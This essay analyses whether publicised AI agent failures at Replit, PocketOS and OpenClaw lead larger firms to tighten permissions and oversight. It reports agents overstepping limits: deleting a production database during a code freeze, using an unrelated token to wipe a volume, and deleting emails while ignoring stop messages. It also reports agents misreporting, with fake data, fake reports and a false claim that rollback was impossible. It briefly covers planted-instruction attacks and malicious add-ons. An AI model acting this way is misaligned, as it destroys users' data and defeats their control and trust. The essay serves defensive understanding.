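# Do early AI agent failures make mainstream firms more careful?

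## Early and mainstream users of AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending email or changing data. An agent's mistake can therefore delete a user's database, whereas a chatbot's mistake leaves the user with a bad answer. Hobbyists and startups gave agents broad access before most large companies did, and some of those agents deleted data, emptied inboxes or exposed passwords. The best-known cases involve Replit (a coding platform), OpenClaw (an open-source assistant) and PocketOS (a small software company). Large companies now deploy agents in growing numbers, and observers disagree about whether the earlier failures have made these companies any safer.

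### What an agent can reach

The language model inside an agent only produces text, and a surrounding program acts on it. The program sends the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model writes a request, for example to run a particular database command. The program runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request. This continues until the task is complete or something interrupts it. A coding agent can go through this loop hundreds of times in an afternoon while nobody reads most of the steps.

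An AI agent needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) to act on a company's systems. Its permissions are the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take, with those credentials. A database that receives a delete command checks only that the credential is valid, so it can carry out a deletion that was a mistake or that nobody wanted. Attackers can exploit this too. The model receives its instructions and its working material in one stream of text, so an attacker can plant instructions in an email or a web page. If the model follows them, the attacker can use whatever the agent's credentials open.

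Software developers usually keep at least two versions of a system. Production is the live version, with real customers and real records. A test environment is a copy for trying things out, and it is isolated if nothing inside it can affect the live system. The same AI agent is far more dangerous with a production credential than in an isolated test environment. Harm per deployment is the expected damage from one agent deployment in a year, calculated as the chance of an incident times its severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 10% chance each year of deleting something it should have left alone, regardless of where it runs. In the test environment, the repair takes $50 of somebody's time, so the expected harm is $5. With a production credential, the same deletion costs $500,000 in lost records and customers, so the expected harm is $50,000.

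The company can bring that number down without changing the model. If a person has to approve every deletion and catches four out of five bad ones, the chance falls to 2% and the expected harm to $10,000. If the company also keeps backups that the agent's credential cannot reach, and restoring them costs $20,000, the expected harm falls to $400. A read-only credential prevents deletion altogether but doesn't prevent leaks. Security engineers have long applied the same principle, called least privilege, to human staff by granting only the access a task requires. According to Zee News' *Indian enterprises must move beyond AI pilots to measurable business outcomes*, AI researcher Toby Walsh listed least privilege, human oversight and sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) among the safeguards that companies with autonomous agents need.

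### Tail deployers and mainstream firms

A tail deployer is a user, often a hobbyist or startup, who gives agents far more access or freedom than most organisations do at the time. The term refers to the tail, or thin end, of a statistical distribution. A mainstream firm is a typical established company, not one of the earliest or most permissive users.

Many tail deployers probably know what they are doing. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, Cisco president Jeetu Patel observed that technically skilled users took up OpenClaw quickly while everyone else found it too complex. This is one executive's impression, but it fits the tool, since connecting an agent to a mail account and a command line takes some skill.

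Company size is also a poor guide to which firms are tail deployers, because what matters is how much access their agents have and how closely people oversee them. Many tail deployers are startups, partly because nobody there needs a security department's permission. But a large bank that lets an agent change its live payment system with no human review is also a tail deployer in that respect. A three-person company is not one if its agent can only access a copy of the database. Firms can adopt agents widely while still limiting their access and keeping them under human oversight. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 staff, 75% were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of agent. Only 15% were even considering agents that work without human oversight, according to Express Computer's *Gartner survey finds just 15%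 of IT application leaders are considering, piloting*. Tata Consultancy Services later surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and found that 10% of organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without human approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

Evidence on how much large firms' agents can access is less consistent. PYMNTS, a business publication with a research arm, reported in November 2026 that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI but that 78% would limit agents to reading company directories. Only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, with 77% of 1,000 IT decision-makers in the US, the UK and Germany saying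 that agents have, or would have, full or extensive access to the relevant data and systems. Some of the gap comes from the wording. Full access to the "relevant" data may be quite narrow, and "have, or would have" mixes present fact with intention. SnapLogic also sells software that connects agents to company data. Still, the two results are too far apart to support a confident estimate of what a typical large firm's agents can access. Both also rely on executives' answers, and an audit of the agents' credentials would be much better evidence.

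Executives can also answer only for the agents they know about. Because of shadow use, which is employees' use of a tool at work without the organisation's approval, one firm can be in both the mainstream and the tail. For example, an insurer's official agent might draft letters for a clerk to check and send, while an engineer in a hurry runs a personal agent on a work laptop that holds a key to the production database. The insurer's written policy is cautious, but the engineer's agent has the same kind of access as a hobbyist's, and it can reach customers' records.

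The words "at the time" in the definition of a tail deployer also matter, because access that looks reckless one year can be ordinary two years later. A firm can reach what used to be the tail just by keeping up with its competitors. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some production changes on automated checks alone or were building towards that within a year. But the share had been 75% a month earlier, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026).

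### How many firms use agents

The use of AI agents has recently grown most clearly at the largest companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people at all levels of seniority, conducted between May 4 and June 8, 2026. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, and asked how much each respondent's organisation used them in a list of business functions. Of the 595 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% reported that agents had reached the scaling phase, beyond experiments and pilots, in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among the 1,035 respondents at smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

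The 40% is a share of respondents, so it only roughly matches the share of large companies. One function is also enough to qualify, so a company can belong to the 40% because its help desk runs on agents, even if no other department uses them. Among respondents from firms of every size, the share scaling agents is highest in IT, at 12%, and lowest in manufacturing, at 3%, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

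The analyst firm Gartner surveyed more than 2,000 chief information officers and technology executives in the second quarter of 2026 and found that 71% of organisations expected to deploy agentic AI within the next 12 months (Gartner, 2026). A year before, Gartner (2025) had reported that 64% of technology executives planned to do so within 24 months. So a somewhat larger share now expects to deploy in half the time. Some of these plans may be delayed, and some of the 71% may already run agents and intend to add more.

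Other surveys give figures from 15% to 89%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they count as use. The 89% reported by PYMNTS covers any use of agentic AI at large US companies. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reports that 79% of 2,005 executives surveyed in 17 industries had agents in production. Genpact, the outsourcing company that ran the survey, sells AI services. Инк covered a Deloitte survey of 501 executives: about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, 43% were expanding their use and 42% were testing a few. Those shares add up to 100%, so Deloitte seems to have left out companies with no agents, and even among users, large-scale coordinated use was uncommon.

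Much of the rise from 27% to 40% came in the same year that the early failures made the news, so the publicity did not stop large firms as a group from expanding their use of agents. Adoption figures cannot measure whether these firms expanded with better safeguards than they otherwise would have had.

### Four responses to someone else's failure

Suppose a startup's agent wipes its production database and the technology chief of a large retailer hears about it. She might ignore the story, perhaps because she never connects it with her own company or because she decides that the startup was careless in a way her staff are not. In that case, the retailer's harm per deployment does not change.

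She might ban the product that the startup used. This helps if the product was at fault, for example because a default setting let the agent run any command without asking. It helps much less if the credential was the problem, because a rival product with the same key can delete the same records. Gartner's analysts do not regard blocking or tightly restricting agents as a long-term solution, according to InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026). Employees who cannot use approved tools are likely to turn to unapproved ones, and management then knows less about which tools are in use and what data they reach. A strict ban could therefore create the kind of tail deployment that it was supposed to prevent.

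A third possibility is to delay adoption, which avoids accidents with approved agents while the retailer waits. But if it starts two years later with the same broad credentials and no one approving deletions, its expected harm per deployment is still $50,000 in the example above. Waiting can reduce that harm if vendors use the time to build safer products or the retailer uses it to separate its test systems from its live ones.

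The retailer can instead change its practice. When such a change results from another organisation's experience, it is called vicarious learning. The retailer can issue narrower credentials, keep agents in test environments until a person releases their work, require approval for irreversible actions, and store backups out of the agents' reach. Gartner similarly advises infrastructure managers to keep a central register that treats every agent as a machine identity, require human sign-off for high-impact actions, and have a way to cut off a runaway agent, according to IT-Online's *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (2026). Measures like these carry over when the company switches products or expands. Of the four responses, only changing practice makes a later deployment safer in itself.

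A ban, a delay and a change of practice can all look like caution from outside, but firms may be slow to adopt agents for other reasons. About one in five of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said that operating costs limit their organisation's use of AI. Holding back agents to save money doesn't show that a company has learned about permissions from incidents such as another company's deleted database.

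### Three views of what early failures do

One view is that mainstream firms learn from early users' failures and tighten permissions and oversight before they deploy agents at scale. If so, firms that had no incident of their own should adopt specific controls after well-publicised incidents elsewhere. They should then have less harm per deployment than early users had, even when their agents do comparable work.

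A less hopeful view is that mainstream firms blame early failures on amateurs and carry on much as before. If so, large firms would change their controls little after an incident elsewhere, but a good deal after one of their own. The same mistakes, such as giving an agent an overly broad credential or leaving a backup within its reach, would recur at companies with far more to lose.

The remaining view is that early failures make mainstream firms hold back for a while, but competition and convenience later lead them to loosen their restrictions, and the harm follows. This view predicts few serious incidents at large firms at first, then more as agents get wider access. We would also expect few early incidents if firms had learned from the failures, so a quiet year or two cannot show which view is right. The two views predict different incident rates once firms start giving agents production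 credentials on a large scale.

Postponed harm could also be larger in total, even if firms learn something. In the invented example, ten deployments at $50,000 each come to $500,000 of expected harm a year, while two hundred deployments with human approval, at $10,000 each, come to $2 million. Gartner forecasts, according to InfoCom, that a large company will go from about 15 agents in 2025 to as many as 150,000 by 2028. To keep total harm constant, the company would have to cut the expected harm from each agent by a factor of ten thousand. If the forecast is a hundred times too high, it would still have to cut it by a factor of a hundred. Most of those agents would presumably do small jobs with narrow permissions, which would make the reduction easier to achieve as long as their permissions stay narrow.

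## Three early incidents and what caused them

The lessons a firm can draw from the early failures depend on their causes. A careful firm has little to fix if the cause was a careless user, but if a product gave agents too much access by default, every customer of that product has the same problem. An incident is an event in which an agent's action, or an attack through an agent, causes loss, exposure or disruption. The best-known incidents had several causes. At Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw, agents made errors, users had setups that let those errors do damage, and vendors had designed products that made such setups easy to create.

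### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software founders. In July 2025 he tried vibe coding, which means describing the software you want and letting an AI write the code. He used Replit's agent to build a web app for a database of business contacts. The agent ran on two models from the AI company Anthropic, according to the technology news site The Stack. The project went well at first, and on July 17 he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). By then he had run up more than $800 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan.

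The next day, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and then he discovered that it had deleted his database. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Replit has a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed all earlier versions and that rollback could not restore a database. Lemkin tried rollback anyway and reported on July 19 that it had worked. Fortune wrote that he recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Both can be true if he used Replit's rollback function himself, as his post suggests. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*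 page still mentions "significant data loss", which is misleading if the rollback restored the records. The case was closer to a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or recovery.

Most of this story comes from Lemkin's own posts, and he did not publish his full prompts. The Stack also described "production" as a rather grand term for what looked like a quickly built pet project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this should never be possible.

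The agent made two errors. It deleted the records, and it made a false claim about rollback that could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it and given up. SaaStr attributes the false claim to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the claim himself. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

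Lemkin's main safeguard was telling the agent, eleven times in capital letters, not to make changes. But an instruction to the agent does not stop the database from carrying out a delete command. When he tried another freeze on July 20, the agent broke it within seconds. He could have kept the real contact records out of the project until the app was finished, or stored a copy elsewhere.

Replit's design made his mistake easy to make. At the time, a Replit app used a single database for both development and live data, so the agent worked on real records whenever it tested something. SaaStr admits it never imagined the two would be the same database. An experienced engineer might have checked, but Replit was promoting its product to people with no coding skills. Replit also had no way to enforce a code freeze and no mode that let users discuss plans with the agent without risking changes.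 It started to separate the databases within days. If it had done so earlier, the same agent with the same instructions could have deleted only test data.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike Lemkin, he had a separate staging environment for testing. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the agent was doing a routine task there.

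According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage unit at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task and sent a delete command through Railway's API. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes, including the one with the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old.

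On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered the database and the customer is running again with all its data. This account differs from Crane's first post mostly because Crane wrote before the recovery. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on April 27, and added that the data was restored "apparently in full".

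The two accounts differ on backups. Crane suspected that Railway had no way to recover the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and the delete command only made the backups look unavailable on screen. If so, the data was never gone, but PocketOS's customers still had to get through the weekend without it. A backup protects a business much less if neither the customer nor, apparently, the vendor's support staff can tell for days whether it is usable.

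They also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives its holder complete control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, although he conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token had the broadest scope, the whole account. Crane still has a point, because he also wanted tokens limited by operation, and the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists only restrict where the holder can act. A token limited to the production environment would have been enough to manage domains there, but it could presumably still have deleted the production database. A token that could only change domains could not have deleted any data.

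The agent made serious errors. It deleted the volume without being asked to delete anything, used a credential unrelated to its task, and did not check what the volume contained. PocketOS, the user, had left a powerful, long-lived token in a file the agent could read. It also had no recent backup outside Railway's volume, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane does not mention whether he had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands, so it is unclear whether a person could have stopped the deletion.

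Railway's API was the last place where the deletion could have been stopped. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. That made some sense when API calls came mainly from scripts that engineers had written and tested. An agent makes up its commands as it goes, so it is more likely to send one that no engineer intended. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

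Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails that can stop destructive commands. He had added written safety rules of his own, and they failed too. One rule forbade destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what the agent did. Rule writers cannot foresee every harmful command, but removing the token's permission to delete would have stopped this one without anyone having to foresee it. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, called the deletion an access control failure, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. His company sells access controls, but the details of the case support him.

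### The agents' confessions

Both agents wrote something like a confession afterwards. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called what it did "a catastrophic failure on my part". The Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken, and Live Science took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from that list. These texts helped make the incidents famous, but they are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

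A language model explains its behaviour the way it writes everything else, by producing text that plausibly continues the conversation. The conversation usually includes the commands it ran, so the model can often describe those correctly, but there is no record of a motive. When an angry user asks why the agent destroyed his data, an apology with a list of failings is a very natural continuation, whatever led to the command. Software engineer Sean Goedecke noticed that Lemkin had even asked for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. His *Do not yell at the language model* advises against forcing such admissions. A model can also describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time someone asks the same question, according to Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025).

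The Replit agent falsely claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. It also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been working with it for only about nine days. Some of the contact data may have been older. Nobody can check the agent's claim that it panicked, and it would be a mistake to conclude that a calmer model would have left the database alone.

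The Cursor agent's text is better supported. Its statement that it deleted a volume without being asked agrees with Abdelwahab's description of the request Railway received. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a model reading the log afterwards could have produced the same explanation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* accordingly advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

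Another firm that takes the confessions literally will probably conclude that the agents needed stricter instructions or a better conscience. The token's scope and the shared database are documented independently of anything the agents wrote, and they suggest cheaper and more reliable fixes.

### OpenClaw, early 2026

OpenClaw was a different kind of case because thousands of people were running the same tool, and it went wrong in several unrelated ways. Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It connects a language model to the user's computer, where it can read files, run commands and manage email. The user gives it orders through a chat app such as WhatsApp. In late January 2026 Steinberger renamed it Moltbot, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that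 the project gained 60,000 stars within four days on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and had more than 250,000 by March 3. Stars are similar to "likes", so they measure attention better than use.

Counts of OpenClaw copies on the public internet give a better idea of use, but they are easy to misread. The security company Bitsight counted 679 exposed instances on January 27 and 31,674 by February 8, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. Cruz, writing for Bitsight in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, explains that the total includes every distinct instance found in daily internet scans since January 27. A copy that was online for one afternoon still counted on February 8, so the number online at any one moment was probably lower. The scans also checked only OpenClaw's default port (a numbered channel for network connections), so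 they would have missed copies that used another one.

Other companies got different numbers. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances as of January 31. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances associated with only 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The counts all show that people put tens of thousands of these agents on the public internet within weeks, but they don't show precisely how fast the number grew.

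A stranger can reach the control page of an "exposed" agent but may not be able to use it. From the OpenClaw version onwards, the software required a password or token, though Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". Older versions could run without a password, and people were still installing one of these, Moltbot, after the second name change. An attacker who gets in can give the agent orders just as its owner can. When Cruz asked Bitsight's test copy for the key to its language model account, the agent searched the computer, found the key and handed it over.

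Users caused much of this exposure themselves. OpenClaw's default setting, which was safer than Replit's or Railway's, accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The installer displays explicit security warnings, and Steinberger had warned that most non-technical people should not install the software. But many users changed the network setting so they could reach their assistant from anywhere, and OpenClaw then blocked the connection with an error message. Some of them set up a relay program that made outside visitors look local to OpenClaw. Others disabled the check with an option named in the error message.

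It is hard to tell how many of these users worked at established firms. Cruz reports instances in healthcare, finance, insurance and government. Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, a later tally by industry, attributes about 95% of its more than 54,000 observations to technology companies and only 11 observations to finance. But the technology share includes hosting companies that rent out servers, so a bank employee using a rented server would be counted there too. An agent on an office laptop behind a company firewall would not normally appear in any of these scans.

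Attackers also reached users through add-ons. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, offers "skills", which are packages that teach the agent new tasks. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, according to Li and colleagues. The number of malicious skills found later rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened. They posed as productivity or cryptocurrency tools and stole passwords and crypto wallets, TechTarget reports. Neither figure measures how many people were harmed, since a malicious skill may never be installed.

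This kind of attack can work even if the agent misjudges nothing, because once a user installs the skill, the attacker's code can access whatever the agent can. ClawHub's design was a larger problem than users' lack of suspicion. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill, and nobody reviewed the code. OpenClaw introduced security scanning only after researchers had exposed the campaign.

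The data exposure at Moltbook was a separate failure, though people often mention it together with OpenClaw. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post messages, and many of those agents run on OpenClaw. A website can leak the data that users or their agents give it, no matter how well the agents behave.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known OpenClaw accident involved no attacker. Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, and it had worked well. In February 2026 she connected it to her real one. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to," but it deleted more than 200 emails.

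She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and stopped it there. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it would not happen again. This is the same kind of text as the Replit and Cursor confessions, and the promise alone does not protect against a repeat.

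Yue believes that compaction was the cause, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, and the model loses any instruction the summary leaves out. The real inbox was much larger than the toy one, which would explain why the same workflow failed after succeeding for weeks. This is her inference, though, and it does not obviously explain why the agent ignored the new messages from her phone. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the plain word "stop", as Tom's Hardware reported. If they are right, longer or differently worded messages may have reached the model as ordinary text without triggering the command.

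The agent wrongly deleted emails without approval. Yue also made a mistake by giving it delete access, since it only had to make suggestions and could have done that with read-only access. OpenClaw's design let her request for confirmation exist only as text in the model's context. A confirmation step in the software, outside the model, would have survived compaction.

She clearly had more than an amateur's knowledge, since few people have a job closer to the question of why AI systems disregard instructions. She had also tested the agent before trusting it, which many firms would regard as good practice, but the test was too small to reveal the problem. Software engineer Chris Boyd also had this sort of trouble when he gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account and it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages, according to The Daily Star.

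But Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. The label partly fits, because she was running an experimental tool on her own inbox, with no security team to review its permissions and no colleague to ask why it needed to delete anything. A large company can supply those checks, but if it doesn't, hiring people with her expertise will not make up for them. Companies can also become overconfident after a successful pilot, since they routinely use small pilots to decide whether to expand a project.

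### Five conditions

The table below shows whether five conditions held in each case. The OpenClaw column covers only Yue's inbox, because the exposed instances and malicious skills had different causes and no single agent or user. "Present" means the dangerous condition existed.

Confirmation counts as missing if nothing outside the model enforced it, so Lemkin's all-caps instructions and Yue's request do not count. PocketOS had a staging environment, but an agent working there could delete the live database, so test and production were not really separate. Yue's toy inbox was separate from her real one, and she connected the real one on purpose. The agent at PocketOS deleted the backups on the volume, but Railway's offsite copies survived. Lemkin's rollback worked, but it is unclear whether his agent could have destroyed the saved versions. It is also unclear whether Yue could get her emails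 back.

The table covers only three famous failures, so it cannot show how much any condition raises the chance of an incident. Many firms may have had all five conditions without losing anything. The table does help identify what would have stopped each accident. Read-only access would have protected Yue's emails, a token limited to domain changes would have protected PocketOS's database, and a separate test database would have protected Lemkin's records. None of these measures depends on the agent following instructions. In principle, a large firm could apply them just as easily, although it has many more tokens and databases to check.

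| Condition | Replit | PocketOS | OpenClaw (Yue's inbox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | Present | Present | Present |
| No confirmation before destructive actions | Present | Present | Present |
| Test and production not separated | Present | Present | Absent |
| Backups within reach | Unknown | Present | Unknown |
| Action beyond the task | Present | Present | Present |

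## The view that others' failures teach caution

A company learns slowly about the risks of its own agents. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of deleting something it should have left alone. Each year, about nine in ten companies using it will have no accident, and each of them can take that as evidence that its setup is fine. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, call a good outcome from a bad process a spurious success and argue that it makes learning harder. A single company would wait ten years on average for its first accident. But a thousand companies with the same setup would have about a hundred accidents in the first year, and a company that heard about a few of them could fix its own setup without losing any data.

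Firms outside the mainstream have accidents with AI agents first, and mainstream firms can learn from those accidents with almost no losses of their own. This is the best reason to think that learning from others' failures could make agents safer.

### Five premises

Suppose again that a startup's agent wipes its database. The accident can make a large retailer safer only if it becomes public and somebody identifies its cause. People at the retailer must then find the same cause in their own systems and be able to remove it. The change also has to last until the retailer's agents have enough access to do serious damage.

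If any of these premises is false, the retailer ends up no safer. It can't learn from an accident that the startup kept quiet. If it misreads the cause, it will fix the wrong thing. It may understand the cause but have nobody with the time to review ten thousand credentials. And if it narrows its agents' credentials in March but a new team hands out broad ones in September, the agents are soon as dangerous as before.

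An argument that needs all five premises to hold is weak even if each one is fairly reliable. If each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, all five hold only about 33% of the time. With three incidents, the chance that all five hold for at least one rises to about 70%. But that calculation treats the incidents as independent, and they probably aren't, because a retailer that has no list of its tokens can't act on any of the three.

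The best-known cases became public because Lemkin and Crane posted about them. It is harder to know how many similar accidents stayed private. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues more generally that observers see a biased sample of organisations, since many that failed have disappeared and the business press prefers successes. UW–Madison's *Study* (2000) describes a review by Anne Miner and colleagues of about 50 failures and near-failures in 33 industry histories. They found that organisations sometimes learn from the failures of others, but warned that firms disguise their failures.

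Firms can still draw the wrong lesson from a public accident. In the PocketOS accident, an agent assigned to work in staging reached the live database with a token it found in a file. *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, a newsletter from the non-profit Freedom of the Press Foundation, blames the accident partly on a decision to give the agent access to production code. A company that relied on this account might keep its agents in staging, as PocketOS did, and still leave its tokens where an agent can find them.

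Professional investigators get causes wrong too. According to Dahlin and colleagues, investigators had blamed operators for 70% to 80% of industrial accidents, but a re-examination reported by the sociologist Charles Perrow put the share at 30% to 40%. Miner's group noted that competitors tend to avoid practices that people have wrongly blamed for a failure. After an agent failure, companies might drop a good coding tool that was wrongly blamed and feel safer as a result.

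### Warnings to larger companies

In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Ross McKerchar, chief information security officer at the security company Sophos, argues that there is clearly demand for agents with real power, because OpenClaw attracted so many users so quickly despite being a small open-source project that can be expensive to run. He expects such agents to get into critical business processes before anyone has a robust way to secure them, so he thinks companies should start working out how to manage the risk.

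His immediate advice is to treat OpenClaw as a research project and run it only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. He thinks most organisations with reasonably mature controls can enforce this or block the tool altogether. If they block it, he wants them to give staff a list of approved alternatives.

Crane addressed his post to every founder and engineering leader, and to reporters who cover AI infrastructure. He wanted them to look beyond the surface story of an AI that deleted some data. "We will not be the last unless this gets airtime," he wrote. He told Railway's customers to audit the scope of their tokens, make sure Railway's volume backups were not their only copy, and reconsider connecting Railway's interface for AI agents to production. He also listed changes vendors should make, including publishing recovery times and adding a confirmation step that an agent cannot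 complete by itself. An engineer at a large firm could check any of the firm's suppliers against that list.

Researchers at Akamai, which sells network and security services, turned OpenClaw's problems into a general checklist. In *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, Zavodchik and Ganor (2026) call the tool's vulnerabilities "a blueprint for what we must build correctly". They take ten categories of agent risk from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describe how each applies to OpenClaw, and recommend a defence. For example, most copies of OpenClaw ran with all the privileges of the person who started them, so Zavodchik and Ganor advise giving each agent its own account with narrow, temporary permissions. OpenClaw also keeps its memory in files that it can edit, where an attacker's instruction could sit for weeks before taking effect. They therefore advise companies never to let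 an agent change its own operating rules because of something it read.

Much of this advice relies on tools that large companies already have, which supports the premise that they can act. The evidence for that premise is stronger for accidental deletions than for attacks. A database administrator can quickly revoke an agent's permission to delete records. But McKerchar points out that language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, and that it's unclear whether anyone can solve this. Even a company that fully understands the danger of planted instructions can therefore only limit what a hijacked agent can reach.

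Sophos and Akamai have a commercial interest in these warnings. McKerchar's article mentions Sophos's managed detection service and its new protection against OpenClaw, and Zavodchik and Ganor's article ends by inviting readers to contact an expert. Security vendors earn more when large companies conclude that hobbyists' troubles apply to them too, so that claim needs independent support. The vendors' practical advice deserves more trust, because a company can follow most of it without buying anything.

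The same interest also helps spread the lessons. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large companies, brought Crane to its K26 conference in Las Vegas soon after the deletion. According to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, the story had gone viral without anyone getting into the details, so an employee asked Crane to share his screen and go through what had happened. Risk managers at large firms who wouldn't read a startup founder's post on X may well watch that recording.

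These people argue that large companies should learn from others' failures, but none claims that companies will. Crane's appeal for airtime suggests he doubted it would happen without publicity. To find out whether firms do change after someone else's failure, we have to look at older industries, where researchers have decades of records.

### Banks, rockets and data breaches

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether US commercial banks became more likely to survive after other banks or thrifts (savings institutions that mainly make home loans) failed or came close to collapse and recovered. Trouble at local banks and thrifts improved a bank's survival more than trouble at distant ones. Near-failures of banks helped more than outright failures, but for thrifts the two had the same effect.

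Dahlin and colleagues explain why near-failures teach other banks more than collapses do, even though collapses are more dramatic. A failed bank disappears and people forget it, whereas people at a bank that recovers can still describe what went wrong and how they fixed it. PocketOS fits this description well. It got its data back and stayed in business, and its founder explained at a conference what had gone wrong.

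Survival is a rough measure of learning, however. When a local bank collapses, its rivals can pick up its customers, which could help them survive even if they learn nothing. The result for bank near-failures is harder to explain this way, because a bank that recovers is still a competitor. But survival rates can't show what the other banks did differently.

Rocket launches give a clearer measure, since a launch usually either succeeds or fails. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, examined launches by both companies and government space programmes. Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012) puts the sample at 4,663 launch attempts by 36 organisations in nine countries, from Sputnik 1 in October 1957 to March 2004. It counts 443 failures, while strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* gives 426. Madsen and Desai found that an organisation's launches were less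 likely to fail after earlier failures, whether its own or others'. Earlier successes, its own or others', had no effect that they could distinguish from zero.

Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly the knowledge faded. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes, according to strategy+business. If the 89% rate continued, about half of the knowledge would remain after six years and a quarter after twelve. These percentages measure how long the knowledge lasted, not how much safer it made the next launch. Madsen and Desai claim that organisations improved on their own earlier record more after failures than after successes. The magazine also writes that organisations with failures on record later failed less often than those without any, a reading that Madsen and Desai explicitly reject in the passage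 that Winnipeg Agilist quotes.

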